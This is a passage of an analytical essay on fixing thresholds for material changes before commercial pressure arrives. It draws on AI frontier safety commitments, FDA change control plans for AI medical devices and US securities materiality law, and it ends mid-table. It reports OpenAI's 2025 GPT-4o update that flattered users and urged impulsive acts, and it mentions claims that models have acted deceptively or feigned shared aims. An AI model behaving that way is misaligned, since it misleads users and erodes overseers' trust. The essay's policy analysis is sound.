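# Setting Thresholds for Material Change in AI Systems Before Commercial Pressure Arrives

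## What a material change threshold is and why it is set in advance

A material change threshold is the point beyond which a change to a system requires new testing, approval, disclosure or safeguards. The developer may make changes below the threshold on its own. Regulators set such thresholds for medical devices, aircraft and banks' risk models, and since 2023 several AI companies have set their own. Many regimes set the threshold before anyone has a particular change in mind, because whoever judges the change later may profit from calling it minor.

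OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, announced five releases between 22 September and 4 November 2026, most of them new models or new versions of models. Running every safety test again for each release would be slow and expensive, so some changes have to pass without fresh review, and somebody has to decide which. In June 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant, one of the models behind ChatGPT, more entertaining in conversation (Gangwar, *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*, 2026). In August, ChatGPT Work, which carries out tasks for the user, became able to act on some websites that require a login (OpenAI, *ChatGPT — Release Notes*). Most people would review the change that gave ChatGPT Work access to people's accounts and approve the change of tone without review, because it looks harmless by comparison.

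OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), however, describes an earlier change of tone that went badly. An April 2025 update made the model GPT-4o flatter its users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update combined several adjustments, including a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each adjustment had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The finished update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reactions. It began to reverse the update three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be "fairly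 subtle", and it later concluded that no launch is really small.

### The parts of a trigger

A threshold has no effect until someone attaches a consequence to it. Together they form a trigger, which has five parts: the quantity measured, the threshold value, the person or body who decides whether a change has crossed it, the consequence, and the rule for amending any of these later. In April 2025, OpenAI had test scores, user ratings, and testers' impressions, but it had not decided in advance what to do if they conflicted. It made that decision at launch time, when it already wanted to launch.

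*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will take a specific action. The paper's example is a model that could coach an amateur through making a weapon of mass destruction.

| Part of the trigger | Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | How well the model can advise a malicious person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise |
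| Line | A substantial chance that this person succeeds, for instance more than 10 percent |
| Who decides | At first the developer, using its own tests; in the long run also outside auditors and regulators |
| Consequence | The developer may release the model only where determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it; failing that, it may neither release nor keep the model |
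| Amendment | Mostly open, apart from an optional clause about competitors who make no such promise |

The last row is the easiest for drafters to neglect. If a developer can rewrite the first four rows at will, it has only stated its present intentions, which may be sincere but are not binding.

### Why a sensible promise is hard to keep

Precommitment means binding oneself now to a later action that one may then prefer to avoid. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), an economics paper, gives the classic account of why anyone would want to do this. It considers a government that would rather have no houses on a flood plain. People would not settle there if they believed the government would never build levees. But they know that once the houses stand, the government will find it best to protect them, so they build the houses and the government builds the levees. The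 government does the best thing available at each moment and still ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan made in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

The mathematics is short. Take two periods, and let S be the social objective, π₂ the policy of the second period, and x₁ and x₂ what people do in the first and the second. A government that chooses only when the second period arrives treats x₁ as settled and picks π₂ so that

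∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that can bind itself beforehand also counts the effect of the expected policy on earlier behaviour, which adds a term to the left-hand side:

∂x₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁).

The two choices agree only when this extra term is zero. It is not zero on the flood plain, because people build houses there when they expect levees. Before 1977, as the economist Fischer wrote in a 1988 review of monetary rules, discretion seemed better than rules because a policymaker free to choose could always do what a good rule would have prescribed. Kydland and Prescott showed that even a well-informed and well-meaning policymaker could do better by committing to a rule in advance.

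The same thing happens to a firm that promises to delay a release if its model fails a safety test. Suppose the chance of failure is one in four. The model earns $100 million if the firm releases it at once and $60 million if the firm holds it back for repairs. Customers who believe the promise sign contracts worth an extra $20 million. The promise is worth making in advance because it costs a quarter of $40 million, or $10 million on average, and brings in $20 million. But once the contracts are signed and the model has failed, the firm earns $40 million more by releasing it immediately than by waiting. The firm now wants to break its promise, even though its preferences haven't changed and it had allowed for the possibility of failure.

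Customers who can do this calculation will not believe the promise, so the $20 million never arrives. The firm needs to face a penalty for breaking the promise. If it would have to pay F with probability p, it keeps the promise when p × F is larger than the extra profit from breaking it.

| Situation after the failed test | Extra profit from releasing now | Penalty needed if payment is certain | Penalty needed if the firm pays half the time |
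|---|---|---|---|
| As foreseen: delay still earns $60 million | $40 million | More than $40 million | More than $80 million |
| A rival is about to launch: delay earns only $10 million | $90 million | More than $90 million | More than $180 million |

A guaranteed penalty of $50 million is therefore enough to make the firm keep its promise in the first situation but not in the second. If the penalty is large enough, the firm never has to pay it, and average earnings rise from $100 million to $110 million once customers trust the promise. The penalty for breaking a voluntary safety policy consists mostly of lost customers, departing staff and irritated legislators, and nobody can say in advance how large it will be.

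### What a stake does to judgment

The arithmetic depends on everyone agreeing that the model failed. A firm with $40 million at stake can instead decide, possibly in good faith, that the model passed, which would cost it less than breaking its promise.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, measured how far professionals lean toward whoever hired them. They gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms in the United States five hypothetical cases on which American accounting rules offered no clear answer. The auditors had five years' experience on average, and nine later withdrew their responses. Half read that the company under audit had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor considering an investment in it. Auditors in the company's role approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with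 21 percent for those in the investor's role (p = .037, meaning a gap this wide would be unusual if the role made no difference).

Eight percentage points is not a large effect, and the auditors' own valuations of the disputed items did not differ significantly between the groups. But the pressure was very light, since there was no real client, no fee, and no need to defend an answer. The auditors also had reason to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice.

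In a second experiment, which used real money, Moore and colleagues had 112 members of the public play buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a company. Afterwards each agent privately estimated the company's value for the experimenters and earned a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million. Whether an agent had earned a flat fee or a share of the client's gains made no significant difference. Buyers' agents guessed that their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

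If this carries over to AI companies, a fixed salary will not make the people who interpret safety tests neutral, because they will still belong to a side and underestimate how much that affects their judgment. Choosing who decides, the third part of a trigger, then deserves at least as much care as setting the line.

### Numbers and words

Stating the trigger as a number leaves the decider less discretion. A numeric rule might require review when a developer uses more than a fixed amount of computing power. A judgment standard uses words that someone must interpret, such as "significantly more capable". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between the two as a question of when to gather information. Rules usually take more resources to create, since the drafter has to work out the answer beforehand. Standards take more resources to use, both for the person deciding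 how to act and for the adjudicator who later judges the act. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

How often decisions are made then matters a good deal. If a numeric rule costs $1 million to work out and almost nothing to apply, while each decision under a judgment standard takes $50,000 of expert time, the rule pays for itself after 20 decisions. A product with monthly updates reaches that point in less than two years, but for something that changes once a decade the standard is cheaper.

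A numerical threshold catches some harmless changes and misses some dangerous ones. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe the amount of computation used in training as easy to measure and forecast, but a very imperfect proxy for risk. They would use it only as a first filter for models that need a closer look, as the EU's AI Act does with its threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Such a filter would miss an existing model gaining access to its users' logged-in accounts, because that requires no further training.

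### The case against committing early

A threshold set early may be in the wrong place because it is set with limited knowledge. Karnofsky concedes that this applies to his own proposal, since much of what people were testing for in 2024 could look ill-conceived within a year or two, and the most important risks might be ones no one had thought of. He adds that some harms build up through many small incidents and are better handled by noticing and reacting than by precommitment. Later that year, Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) argued for releasing risk-management practices early and improving them in use, much as companies do with products.

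Older industries have not agreed on a common threshold either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of how often regulators will tolerate an accident that kills 1,000 people. The limits range from once in a million years to once in a hundred billion years, depending on the industry and country.

*Retroactive if-then commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines promises that someone might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause development if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. The post argues that AI models have since done or nearly done everything on the list, so companies should pause now. A sceptic could argue that the 2020 threshold was a poor one, because models crossed it in experiments long before their behaviour threatened anybody. Both readings come after the fact, and a developer with a model to sell has an obvious reason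 to prefer the sceptic's.

Limited knowledge of future changes is a better reason to write a careful amendment rule than to set no threshold, because whoever decides later will know more but will also have more to gain. Some regimes look for a middle way. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's predetermined change control plans, for example, a medical device maker describes future changes, and how it will test them, before making them.

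### How triggers give way

A developer can avoid a trigger through reclassification, which means describing a change so that it falls below the threshold. The rule remains in place but doesn't apply, because what could have counted as a new model is released as an update. Developers can also defy a trigger openly, but this is probably not the most common way for triggers to fail. Standards that rely on judgment are more vulnerable to reclassification than numeric rules, but numeric rules are vulnerable too, since someone must decide which training runs to count.

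Change splitting means making a large change in steps that each stay below the threshold. Suppose a rule requires review of any update that raises a model's score on some dangerous task by more than 10 percent. Five updates of 4 percent each would not trigger review, but together they would raise the score by about 22 percent. This can happen without bad faith. OpenAI's April 2025 adjustments, for example, each looked like an improvement when the company tested them separately. Drafters can close this gap by requiring every update to be compared with the last reviewed version.

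Redefinition means changing a trigger's measure, threshold or consequence after it has been set. Sometimes this is innocent. American regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which simplified licensing and left the total about the same. It is different when a company weakens a promise that has become a burden. Critics can make this charge against Anthropic, the AI developer that dropped its commitment to pause. A useful test is whether the people who moved the threshold already knew which side of the old one their product was on.

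An escape clause is a term written in advance that allows the trigger to be relaxed. Karnofsky suggests one for voluntary commitments that would let a developer stop complying if someone who has made no such commitment is close to building a more capable model. Otherwise, he argues, careful companies could hold back alone and lose the lead to careless ones. Because the clause is public, customers can at least consider it when deciding how much to rely on the promise. But it would remove the penalty for breaking the promise just as the reward for doing so rises. In the example of the failed test, the rival's launch raises that reward from $40 million to $90 million, and the clause would cut the penalty to zero at the same time. The strength of the promise then depends largely on who decides that a rival is "close".

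### The argument for AI thresholds in 2024

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. (He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) In an if-then commitment, a developer agrees that if a model has capability X, it will delay the model until protections Y are in place. Karnofsky thought this could appeal to people who disagreed about how near the danger was, because those who expected it soon would get protections soon, while those who never expected it would be agreeing to little more than some tests. A company that knew which protections it would need, and roughly when, could also start building them in time.

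Testing for the capability is harder than naming it. The ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and the model, and see whether they produced a weapon more often than a control group without the model. No one can run that experiment, so developers set easier tasks, such as questions about biology, reasoning that a model that fails these is far from having the capability. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a model has it. Karnofsky therefore wants a buffer, so that the protections are required once tests suggest that the capability is near.

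Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly. A capability threshold specifies what a model may be able to do, but not how much danger that ability would bring. Under a risk threshold, for example, an AI system must not increase by more than a given number of percentage points the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They argue for these thresholds partly because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they have seen the estimate, and a limit fixed beforehand removes that decision from them.

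The paper acknowledges this difficulty. A company that cannot move the limit faces pressure to adjust its risk estimate instead, and estimates of AI risk are uncertain enough for it to reach the figure it wants. The paper suggests that regulators check the estimates, or that companies have different assessors judge different steps toward a biological attack so that no single person produces the total. For now, it recommends that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and that both inform decisions without determining them.

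That caution is reasonable because the estimates are so poor, but it defeats part of the purpose of setting a limit in advance. Koessler and colleagues expect a company to weigh other considerations too, including whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. A company that may weigh this against its own threshold is again deciding under the pressure that the threshold was meant to guard against. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He valued them as prototypes for regulation, and thought regulators might be ready to draw on them in about two years.

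## FDA change plans for AI medical devices

Medical device makers in the United States already work under a legal threshold for changes, and since 2022 the law has also allowed them to agree with the FDA in advance on how they will test a future change.

Before selling a moderate-risk device, a manufacturer usually files a notification called a 510(k) to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees, it clears the device. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which is more demanding, and new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device can take the De Novo route. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI devices, most of them through 510(k)s.

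FDA reviews one version of a device, but AI software keeps changing after that. The manufacturer must file again if it makes a major change to the device's intended use or any change that "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change meets this standard. If it decides that a change to a 510(k) device does not, it writes a memo for its own files and releases the update. FDA may not see the memo unless an inspector asks for it.

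### The iRhythm dispute

iRhythm, a company based in San Francisco, sells the Zio AT, a patch that records a patient's heartbeat and transmits irregular rhythms for review. In September 2019 it adjusted one of the system's algorithms to improve its performance. The company's summary of design changes noted that nothing in the algorithm had changed "that would significantly affect any clinical outcome", and iRhythm did not file a new 510(k).

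FDA inspectors visited iRhythm in the summer of 2022, and the agency sent a warning letter the following May (*iRhythm Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 643474*, 2023). FDA reasoned that the adjustment changed the device's performance specifications and could cause it to miss irregular rhythms or report false ones. In its view, iRhythm should have filed because it would have needed patient data to show that the device still worked as well as before. FDA objected that iRhythm had judged the change alone and without the necessary evidence, but did not argue that the new algorithm was worse.

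The letter also mentions two deaths, but these appear in complaints about a limit on how many events the patch could transmit, which was unrelated to the 2019 adjustment. When FDA rechecked iRhythm's estimates of the danger from known faults, it found that the company had underestimated the likelihood of injury in at least one case. The correct figure would have required iRhythm to update its risk documents. Moore and colleagues' experiments would lead one to expect an interested party to err in this direction, although one company's estimates are weak evidence of a general tendency.

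Nearly three years passed between the algorithm change and the inspection, and the penalty was mild at first. MassDevice's *iRhythm has an FDA warning letter over Zio AT quality systems* reports that the company said it could keep making and shipping its products and did not expect a material effect on its results, though it warned that FDA might take further action. Healthcare Dive noted that the letter arrived while iRhythm was trying to sustain a recovery in Zio AT sales. A manufacturer in that position has good commercial reasons to keep updating its product and little immediate reason to fear the consequences of interpreting "significantly" generously.

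### How a change plan works

A predetermined change control plan moves part of this judgment to the device's first review. FDA proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, and in December 2022 Congress added it to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act as section 515C. Under that section, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change consistent with a plan FDA has already approved or cleared. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't use the plan to promise later repairs to an inadequate product. FDA may also require performance targets, labeling, and a notice to users if the device stops working as intended. The EU's AI Act makes a comparable exception for changes planned at the first assessment, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains.

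FDA (2024) detailed what a change control plan for an AI device should contain. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) replaced that guidance in August 2025 and kept its three parts. The guidance only makes recommendations, but a plan becomes part of the device's authorization once FDA accepts it.

In the first part of the plan, the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make. The manufacturer of software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain the model on new scans to reduce false alarms, and to accept scans from two more makes of scanner. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer also has to specify how often it expects to update the software, whether updates will install automatically, and whether every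 hospital will get the same version.

The second part is the modification protocol, which covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the acceptance criteria, which are the scores an updated version must reach. The manufacturer should keep the test data away from the people developing the model and compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one. The third part is the impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

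Every planned change has to stay within the device's intended use, so a plan could not turn the stroke software into a tool for finding brain tumors. Planned changes should generally also stay within the indications for use, which describe the patients and conditions the device is for. *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), by King & Spalding, a law firm that advises manufacturers, notes that FDA's 2023 draft ruled out changes to the indications more firmly. The final version leaves room for a few, such as naming an additional device that the software can work with. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan under the August 2025 guidance still does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

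If the plan lists a change and the manufacturer has followed the protocol, including the performance targets, the manufacturer documents and releases the update. If the plan does not list the change, the ordinary rule applies, and the manufacturer must judge whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If the plan lists the change but the manufacturer has not followed the protocol, FDA expects that the manufacturer will usually need a new submission. Releasing the update anyway would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA could seize it or seek an injunction.

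Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission, preferably with the edits marked. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the August edition as covering the same topics, from the contents of a plan to the modifications that still require a filing. The amendment rule is the most relevant to commercial pressure, because a manufacturer that misses its target cannot lower it alone. It can only ask FDA, which does not profit from the update, to do so.

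### An update that misses by one patient

Suppose the plan for the stroke software sets a minimum for sensitivity, the share of stroke patients whom the software flags. The manufacturer has reserved scans from 400 stroke patients for testing. A good score could partly be luck, so the plan requires the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval, a cautious estimate of the true sensitivity, to be at least 90 percent.

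The plan specifies the Wilson method, a standard formula for such intervals. If p is the share of patients flagged, n the number of patients, and z = 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, then

lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The original software flags 376 of the 400 patients, or 94 percent, which gives a lower bound of 91.2 percent. The update produces a third fewer false alarms, as hospitals have been requesting, but it flags only 371 patients, which gives a lower bound of 89.8 percent. The update fails by one patient, since flagging 372 would have given a lower bound of 90.1 percent.

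Someone who wanted the update to pass would not need to falsify anything:

| Calculation | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As planned: 371 of 400, Wilson method, 95 percent interval | 89.8% | Fails |
| A simpler textbook formula, p − z√(p(1 − p)/n) | 90.2% | Passes |
| A 90 percent interval instead of 95 percent | 90.3% | Passes |
| Two of the missed patients left out because their scans were poor | 90.3% | Passes |

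Each alternative is defensible on its own, but a manufacturer that chose among them after the test would be choosing the result. A well-drafted plan prevents this by specifying the formula, the confidence level, and which scans to exclude before anyone knows how the software has handled them. A plan containing only a commitment to "maintain sensitivity above 90 percent" would leave all the alternatives available, even though it includes a number.

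Even a careful plan leaves other decisions open, most importantly what to do after a failed test. FDA wants the protocol to state that the manufacturer will record an "unresolvable" failure and not release the update. But the manufacturer may test again if an analysis of the cause shows that the failure was unrelated to specific aspects of the plan. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that FDA clarified this in the final guidance, so a failure that the manufacturer can resolve no longer has to block the update.

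Retesting makes sense if, for example, a technician loaded the wrong files, because abandoning a good update would help nobody. But the manufacturer investigates the cause, so the retest rule works much like an escape clause interpreted by the party that benefits from it. If the update's true sensitivity is exactly the 92.75 percent it scored, it would pass on a fresh sample of 400 patients about 47 percent of the time. With two fresh samples, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 72 percent. A plan could limit this risk by capping the number of retests or having an outsider confirm the cause before any retest.

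The manufacturer could also retrain the software and test it again on the same 400 patients. This is legitimate product development, but every attempt reveals something about the test set, and after enough attempts the developers may be fitting the software to those patients. FDA asks manufacturers who intend to reuse test data how they will prevent this, but it does not set a maximum number of uses.

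Finally, the manufacturer could decide that the drop from 376 patients to 371 is insignificant and release the update under the ordinary rule. FDA thinks such a change probably needs a submission, and encourages manufacturers who disagree to talk to its reviewers. The plan makes this form of reclassification much harder to defend, because the file now shows that the update missed a threshold the manufacturer itself proposed.

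### A lung-disease update under a real plan

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors distinguish idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from similar diseases on chest scans. FDA authorized it in 2024 together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update and compares it with the original. At least one author is affiliated with the manufacturer, IMVARIA.

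The original used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it reverts to the original where that information is missing. The plan required version 2, like the original, to have sensitivity above 30 percent and specificity above 80 percent. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears. The plan also required the manufacturer to show that neither measure had fallen by more than 10 percentage points between the two versions.

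Both versions read scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change, with 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed. The lower bound for the change in sensitivity was −1.2 points, well inside the margin. The intervals include zero, so the test is stronger evidence that the update did little or no harm than that it helped.

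A 10-point margin looks generous for software that detects only 41 percent of cases. If its results had a similar spread, an update could have lost nearly five points of sensitivity and stayed within the margin. The floor was stricter here, because version 1's lower confidence bound was 31.0 percent, only one point above it. The two criteria together therefore protected patients better than the margin alone.

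The choice of patients also affected the result. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues consider the 137 patients with thin-slice diagnostic scans the most clinically relevant group, because Fibresolve is meant for scans of that quality. In this group, version 2 had a specificity of 84.5 percent with a lower bound of 76.0 percent, and version 1 had a lower bound of 73.7 percent. Both versions would have failed if the plan had required the lower bound in this group to exceed 80 percent. The group's smaller size widens the interval, and the floors applied to the overall results, so neither version violated the plan. For a floor of 80 percent to be meaningful, though, the plan has to specify which patients' scans it applies to.

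This update was a favorable case for the method. IMVARIA made one planned change, trained the new model on patients outside the test group, and published the outcome. However, the company had already used the same test set to win authorization for version 1. Because the update passed, it also does not show what a manufacturer does after a narrow failure.

### How many manufacturers use plans

Few do. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. As Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports, only 43 of them, or 5.4 percent, had a plan. The researchers looked for four elements in the public record of each plan:

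| Element | Share of plans that publicly reported it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

Among the plans that included notification, 70 percent relied on changes to labels or instructions, while 30 percent provided for writing to users directly. So a hospital may need to read the revised instructions to learn that its software now works differently.

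Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and attribute it to barriers that nobody has yet identified. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, suggests that manufacturers may be deterred because a plan takes substantial work before the first sale, they can't be sure it will speed up later changes, and FDA wants many of them to seek individual advice, which may differ between companies. King & Spalding adds that having to verify the whole device after each modification is a serious obstacle for software that learns continuously. The ordinary rule may also discourage plans, because a manufacturer that expects to justify most updates with a memo has little reason to negotiate for months over a plan that would reduce its discretion.

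There is much less evidence on what happens to patients after updates. IntuitionLabs, a vendor summarizing other people's research, reports that about 5 percent of AI devices have had any adverse event report and 5 to 6 percent have had a recall, mostly because of software bugs. These figures cover AI devices in general, nearly all of which lack a change plan, so they can't show whether planned updates are safer than those released on the basis of a memo. The number of reports may also understate harm, because a doctor may never learn that the software missed a disease, and then nobody files a report.

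The FDA asked for advice in September 2025 on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has since told the agency to assess whether it needs new powers to oversee devices after deployment.

### Whether a plan removes the incentive problem

A plan improves the timing of the decision because FDA and the manufacturer settle the floor before either knows which future updates will fall below it. The manufacturer still has a reason to want a low floor, which will be easier to meet, but it has to persuade a reviewer. FDA can also refuse the plan without refusing the device, since the manufacturer may withdraw a deficient plan and still receive authorization. That makes it easier for a reviewer to insist on a better protocol.

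The reviewer's main difficulty is vagueness, since a protocol that allowed a company to "retrain the model to improve performance" could cover almost anything. Ropes & Gray found it unclear how many changes, and of what kinds, FDA would accept. To make protocols more specific, FDA asks the manufacturer to match every planned change to a particular test, ideally in a table. This should work for software with a narrow task, such as finding strokes, because the possible errors are easy to count, but it is harder for generative AI. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), a presentation on chatbots and similar tools for mental health, listed as an open question how specific planned modifications can be, given the nature of the technology. As of June 2026, FDA did not appear to have authorized any generative AI device, so the method remains untried on the kind of system that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

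Outsiders often cannot judge whether a protocol is vague, because the public versions of more than a quarter of plans omit at least one element. FDA sees the complete plan, which is enough for its own enforcement, and manufacturers have legitimate trade secrets. But if more were public, hospitals and researchers might notice a performance minimum that is too low or ask for the latest test results. Publishing the acceptance criteria and each update's score would reveal little about how the software works. IMVARIA published both for Fibresolve while keeping its full architecture and training procedure private.

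The manufacturer also runs the tests, investigates failures and decides whether an update fits the plan, so FDA relies heavily on manufacturers to audit themselves. In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, Kim (2026) sees this as part of a wider shift from testing products before sale to monitoring them afterwards. He considers the shift unwise because FDA has an unimpressive record of surveillance. Defenders can point to inspections, and to FDA's power to seize devices or to withhold a plan from a company with serious quality problems. The iRhythm case supports both sides, since inspectors found the disputed change, but almost three years late.

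A plan should still make an inspector's job easier. With iRhythm, FDA had to argue about whether a change could significantly affect safety. With the stroke software, an inspector could find 371 in the file where the plan required 372, and ask why the company had released the update. Fixed criteria leave the company less to argue about, which makes a penalty more likely after discovery, but they do not make discovery itself more likely.

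Permitted updates are also open to change splitting, which FDA addresses by recommending that manufacturers compare every version with the original as well as the latest one. If three updates each lowered Fibresolve's specificity by four points, each might stay within the 10-point margin against the version before it, but the second or third would fail against the original. A fixed minimum gives further protection.

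As another safeguard, Section 515C requires a company seeking clearance for a new device to compare it with the version of an existing device that FDA originally reviewed, not one changed under a plan. Otherwise a competitor could start from a slightly weakened device and weaken it a little more. But other companies can use a changed version for comparison if the manufacturer later files a new 510(k) for a device that includes its planned changes and FDA clears it. When reviewing that 510(k), FDA does not intend to reassess the adequacy of the earlier planned changes, although it does want to understand how the device currently performs. Reviewers' chances of noticing a gradual decline therefore depend on how closely they examine current performance.

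Kim's more basic objection is to how the original version reaches the market. He calculates that 96 percent of AI devices came through the 510(k) route, which he describes as a way around safety and efficacy testing. That goes too far, since the Congressional Research Service notes that performance testing is part of the comparison with an existing device. But he makes a good point about the baseline. If the evidence for the first version was thin, showing that the tenth is no worse tells doctors little about whether either helps patients. Kim would consider regulating medical AI as a drug or creating a separate FDA center for it.

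Manufacturers also choose whether to have a plan, as FDA staff stressed in *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for industry. A company can commit to strict tests for the changes it expects to pass and leave more difficult changes to the ordinary rule. The manufacturer still decides whether a change could have a significant effect if the change is outside the plan or the device has no plan, as is the case for roughly 19 in 20 recent AI devices. It makes that decision when it already has an update it wants to release.

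## Materiality in US securities law

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must not mislead investors about anything "material". The word carries heavy legal consequences, but the law does not define it numerically. As with medical devices, the company makes the first judgment itself, but here nobody agrees a line with it beforehand. The company finds out whether it judged correctly if a shareholder sues or if the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), asks questions. The Supreme Court has twice rejected a proposal to replace this judgment standard with a fixed line.

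### What a reasonable shareholder would want to know

In February 1969, National Industries bought 34 percent of the voting shares of TSC Industries and then placed five people on TSC's board. That autumn the board proposed to sell all of TSC's assets to National. TSC's shareholders would receive National's preferred stock and warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a fixed price. The two companies recommended the deal to the shareholders in a proxy statement, the document used to request their votes.

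A shareholder called Northway sued because the proxy statement left out several facts. One was that the investment bank advising on the deal had valued the warrants at about $3.50 each, although they were trading at $5.25. How much this mattered depended on which share prices one used to calculate the premium, the amount by which the offer exceeded the market value of TSC's shares:

| Prices used | Premium on TSC common stock | Premium on TSC preferred stock |
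|---|---|---|
| 7 November, warrants at $5.25 | 22% | 27% |
| 7 November, warrants at $3.50 | 2% | 12% |
| Early October, warrants at $3.50 | 14% | 19% |

A shareholder could work out the first row from the proxy statement. The appeals court relied on the second row and concluded that the companies had published the good news and omitted the bad. The companies preferred the third row, arguing that TSC's shares had already risen by November because investors knew about the offer.

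In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.*, the appeals court ruled for Northway without a trial, reasoning that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The U.S. Supreme Court found this threshold too low in 1976. Managers afraid of being sued over small omissions could "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", which would not help them vote sensibly. The Court instead required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would have considered the missing fact important to the vote. The fact must be likely to have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available, but it need not be important enough to change the vote.

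Under this test, the Court could not say that the omissions were so obviously important that reasonable minds would agree, so it left the question to a trial. It considered such judgments "peculiarly" suited to whoever hears the evidence. The Court did not think that arithmetic could settle materiality, even though the prices in the case were exact to the cent.

### Merger talks that a company denied

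Basic Incorporated made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. From September 1976, its officers and directors held meetings and telephone calls with Combustion Engineering, a larger company, about a possible merger. Basic publicly denied any negotiations in October 1977. In two more statements in 1978, it said it knew of nothing to explain the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978, its board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. People who had sold their shares after the first denial sued because they believed the denials had kept the price down.

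Some appeals courts had a fixed threshold for merger talks, which became material only when the two companies had reached an "agreement in principle" on the price and structure of the deal. Until then, a company could keep the talks secret or even lie about them without breaking Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main antifraud rule.

Supporters of this line argued that most early talks fail, so news of them could mislead investors; that secrecy helps negotiations; and that managers need a rule they can apply easily. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). It quoted another court's remark that the first "assumes that investors are nitwits" who cannot grasp that mergers may fall through. The Court reasoned that secrecy might justify silence, but the case concerned false statements. It accepted that a bright line is easier to follow than a standard, but objected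 that a rule treating any single fact as always decisive must cover too much or too little.

In place of the line, the Court adopted a test from an earlier case, which balances the probability that an event will happen against its magnitude for the company. The opinion speaks of balancing and gives no formula, but multiplying the two is a natural way to see how the test works. Suppose a company's shares trade at $30 and a buyer would pay $45, a gain of $15 a share:

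| Stage of the talks | Chance that the deal closes | Chance × gain | As a share of the price |
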